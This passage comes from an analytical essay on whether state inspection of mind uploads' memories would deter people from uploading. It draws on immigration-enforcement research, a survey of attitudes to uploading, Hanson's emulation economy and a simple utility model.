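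Extra surveillance can also make the watched group less safe. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that Secure Communities made Hispanic people 16 percent more likely to become victims of crime, mostly property crime, and did not change the risk for anyone else. If frightened victims avoid the police, thieves are less likely to be caught. An upload who had learned to fear officials might likewise hesitate to report that someone had stolen a copy of her.

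### Changing legal status

Some people respond to a burden on their group by leaving the group. In August 1996, the US Congress cut many non-citizens off from food stamps and disability payments. Citizenship applications rose from about 540,000 in 1994 to about 1.4 million in 1997. Some immigrants probably applied to protect their benefits. But applications had risen steeply before the law passed, partly because many of the 2.7 million people who gained legal status under a 1986 amnesty were becoming eligible for citizenship.

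Secure Communities seems to have had no such effect. While checking their data, Alsan and Yang found that the citizen share of the Hispanic population did not change when the programme arrived. Becoming a citizen takes years, and immigrants without legal status usually cannot apply at all.

A person who uploads moves from the protected group to the burdened one, the reverse of an immigrant becoming a citizen, and cannot easily return. Biological people could keep their protected status by doing nothing, which is much easier than applying for citizenship, so inspection might deter uploading more than the burdens on non-citizens encourage naturalisation.

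### What people say about uploading

In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked people about privacy. They showed 128 people, recruited online, a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads using clips from a television comedy and a video game. Participants then ranked their three biggest worries about uploading, with three points for the first, two for the second and one for the third.

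| Worry | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |
| Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Who would own my mind | 64 |

The points imply that between 22 and 66 of the 128 participants put hacking or lack of privacy among their top three worries. The item combined two different fears, and the survey did not ask about government inspection. The survey therefore shows that privacy matters to people who think about uploading, but not how many of them would decide against it because of monthly inspections.

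When the researchers asked about the benefits of uploading, respondents clearly favoured being there for loved ones after death. Inspection would damage that benefit, because an upload's children would have the same reason as her friends not to confide in her.

Thirty-eight percent of participants said they would upload if their bodies were dying. In Thornton's 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said so. The increase may be due to the website's stories as much as to any change in public opinion, because the researchers had no comparison group that had not seen them. Neither figure is close to the model's assumption that everyone would upload if nobody were inspected. Some participants had religious objections, and others accepted death.

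### Pressure to upload

People may have less choice than the model suggests if uploads take over the economy. Slate Star Codex illustrates Hanson's forecast with a company that fills a thousand programming jobs by copying one brilliant, hard-working programmer instead of hiring a thousand people. A biological programmer would struggle to buy food or pay rent on the low wages Hanson predicts.

Uploading might not get her job back. Companies in Hanson's forecast copy only the best workers in each field, so an average programmer who uploaded would compete with a thousand copies of a better one. She would benefit mainly from lower living costs, since a modest income can buy a comfortable virtual world. Biological people who own property or shares could do well without uploading, and Hanson expects them to become wealthy patrons of the new economy. The pressure to upload would therefore fall mostly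 on biological people without savings.

In the model, economic pressure raises the relative value of uploading by making it worse to stay biological. If that value rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for everyone, 90 percent of harmless people upload despite the inspections. They would be uploading because their alternatives had become worse, though a government might cite the high rate as proof that the public had accepted its rule.

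The selection effect would also grow stronger. Only 4,000 of the 10,000 dangerous people would upload, leaving 6,000 among just 105,000 people who stayed biological. Nearly 6 percent of that group would be dangerous. Officials might then feel justified in inspecting biological people because of a concentration of danger that their own rule had created.

### No way back

Many choices are easier when people can try them first. Someone who moves to a city and dislikes it can go home, but an upload cannot return to a biological body.

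Chomanski argues that vulnerability is less objectionable when adults accept it freely, as airline passengers do when they trust the crew with their lives. He adds that such dependence usually ends much sooner than an emulation's would. A person who uploaded at 40 would be trusting every government that might rule her over the following centuries.

She would therefore care about future rules as well as present ones. Even in a country that inspected nobody, she might fear that a later parliament would begin by inspecting uploads. In the model, if everyone thought inspection of uploads was 80 percent likely to begin, only 75 percent would upload. Ministers could not reassure them by promising not to inspect uploads, because the next government could break that promise.

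Uncertainty also gives people a reason to wait. Suppose a woman would gain 0.6 from uploading, apart from privacy, but lose 0.8 if uploads were inspected. Her country inspects uploads now but has an even chance of abolishing the rule soon. If she uploads now, her expected privacy loss is 0.4, so she expects a net gain of 0.2. If she waits, and the delay reduces her gain by 0.1, she has an even chance of gaining 0.5 and can stay biological if the rule remains, so she expects to gain 0.25. Waiting is better, even though uploading now would also be worthwhile. If uploads could return to their bodies, she would have no reason to wait.

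### Uploading abroad or stopping halfway

Uploading in a country that does not inspect uploads could protect a person, and it would also change whom her own country could inspect. Suppose the trip costs 0.2. Everyone whose privacy cost is higher than that uploads abroad, and everyone else uploads at home. All 10,000 dangerous people have privacy costs of at least 0.5, so they all go abroad. The home government then inspects 198,000 uploads, none of whom is dangerous.

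In practice, people do not move so freely. Alsan and Yang considered whether Hispanic families had moved between areas in response to Secure Communities and concluded that migration did not explain their results. Anyone uploading abroad would have to travel to a clinic that scans living brains, and there might be only a few in the world. The home government could also demand snapshots from uploaded citizens who returned, though those who stayed abroad could still phone people at home or hire workers there.

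Others might stop at an implant if the law still counted them as biological.

### Waiting until the end

Many people might put off uploading until they were dying, so that they could keep their minds private for their whole biological lives. If uploading were worth 2 to a dying person, the rule would delay uploading more than prevent it, because everyone in the model would eventually upload, including all 10,000 dangerous people.

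A person who waits to upload could die of a stroke or an accident before she reaches a clinic, or lose many of her memories to dementia before the scan. If one in five people died without a usable scan, a rule that led everyone to wait would deprive those people of the lives they could have had as uploads, even though they would never have been subject to the inspections.

Waiting to upload would also protect less than it appears to. The first snapshot would include everything the person still remembered from her biological life, and officials could search those memories unless the law limited searches to thoughts formed after the scan. Anyone who hoped to upload one day would have to live as if officials might eventually read their current thoughts. A man considering a murder at 30 would know that the evidence could turn up when he uploaded at 80. He might decide against the murder, or commit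 it and refuse to upload.
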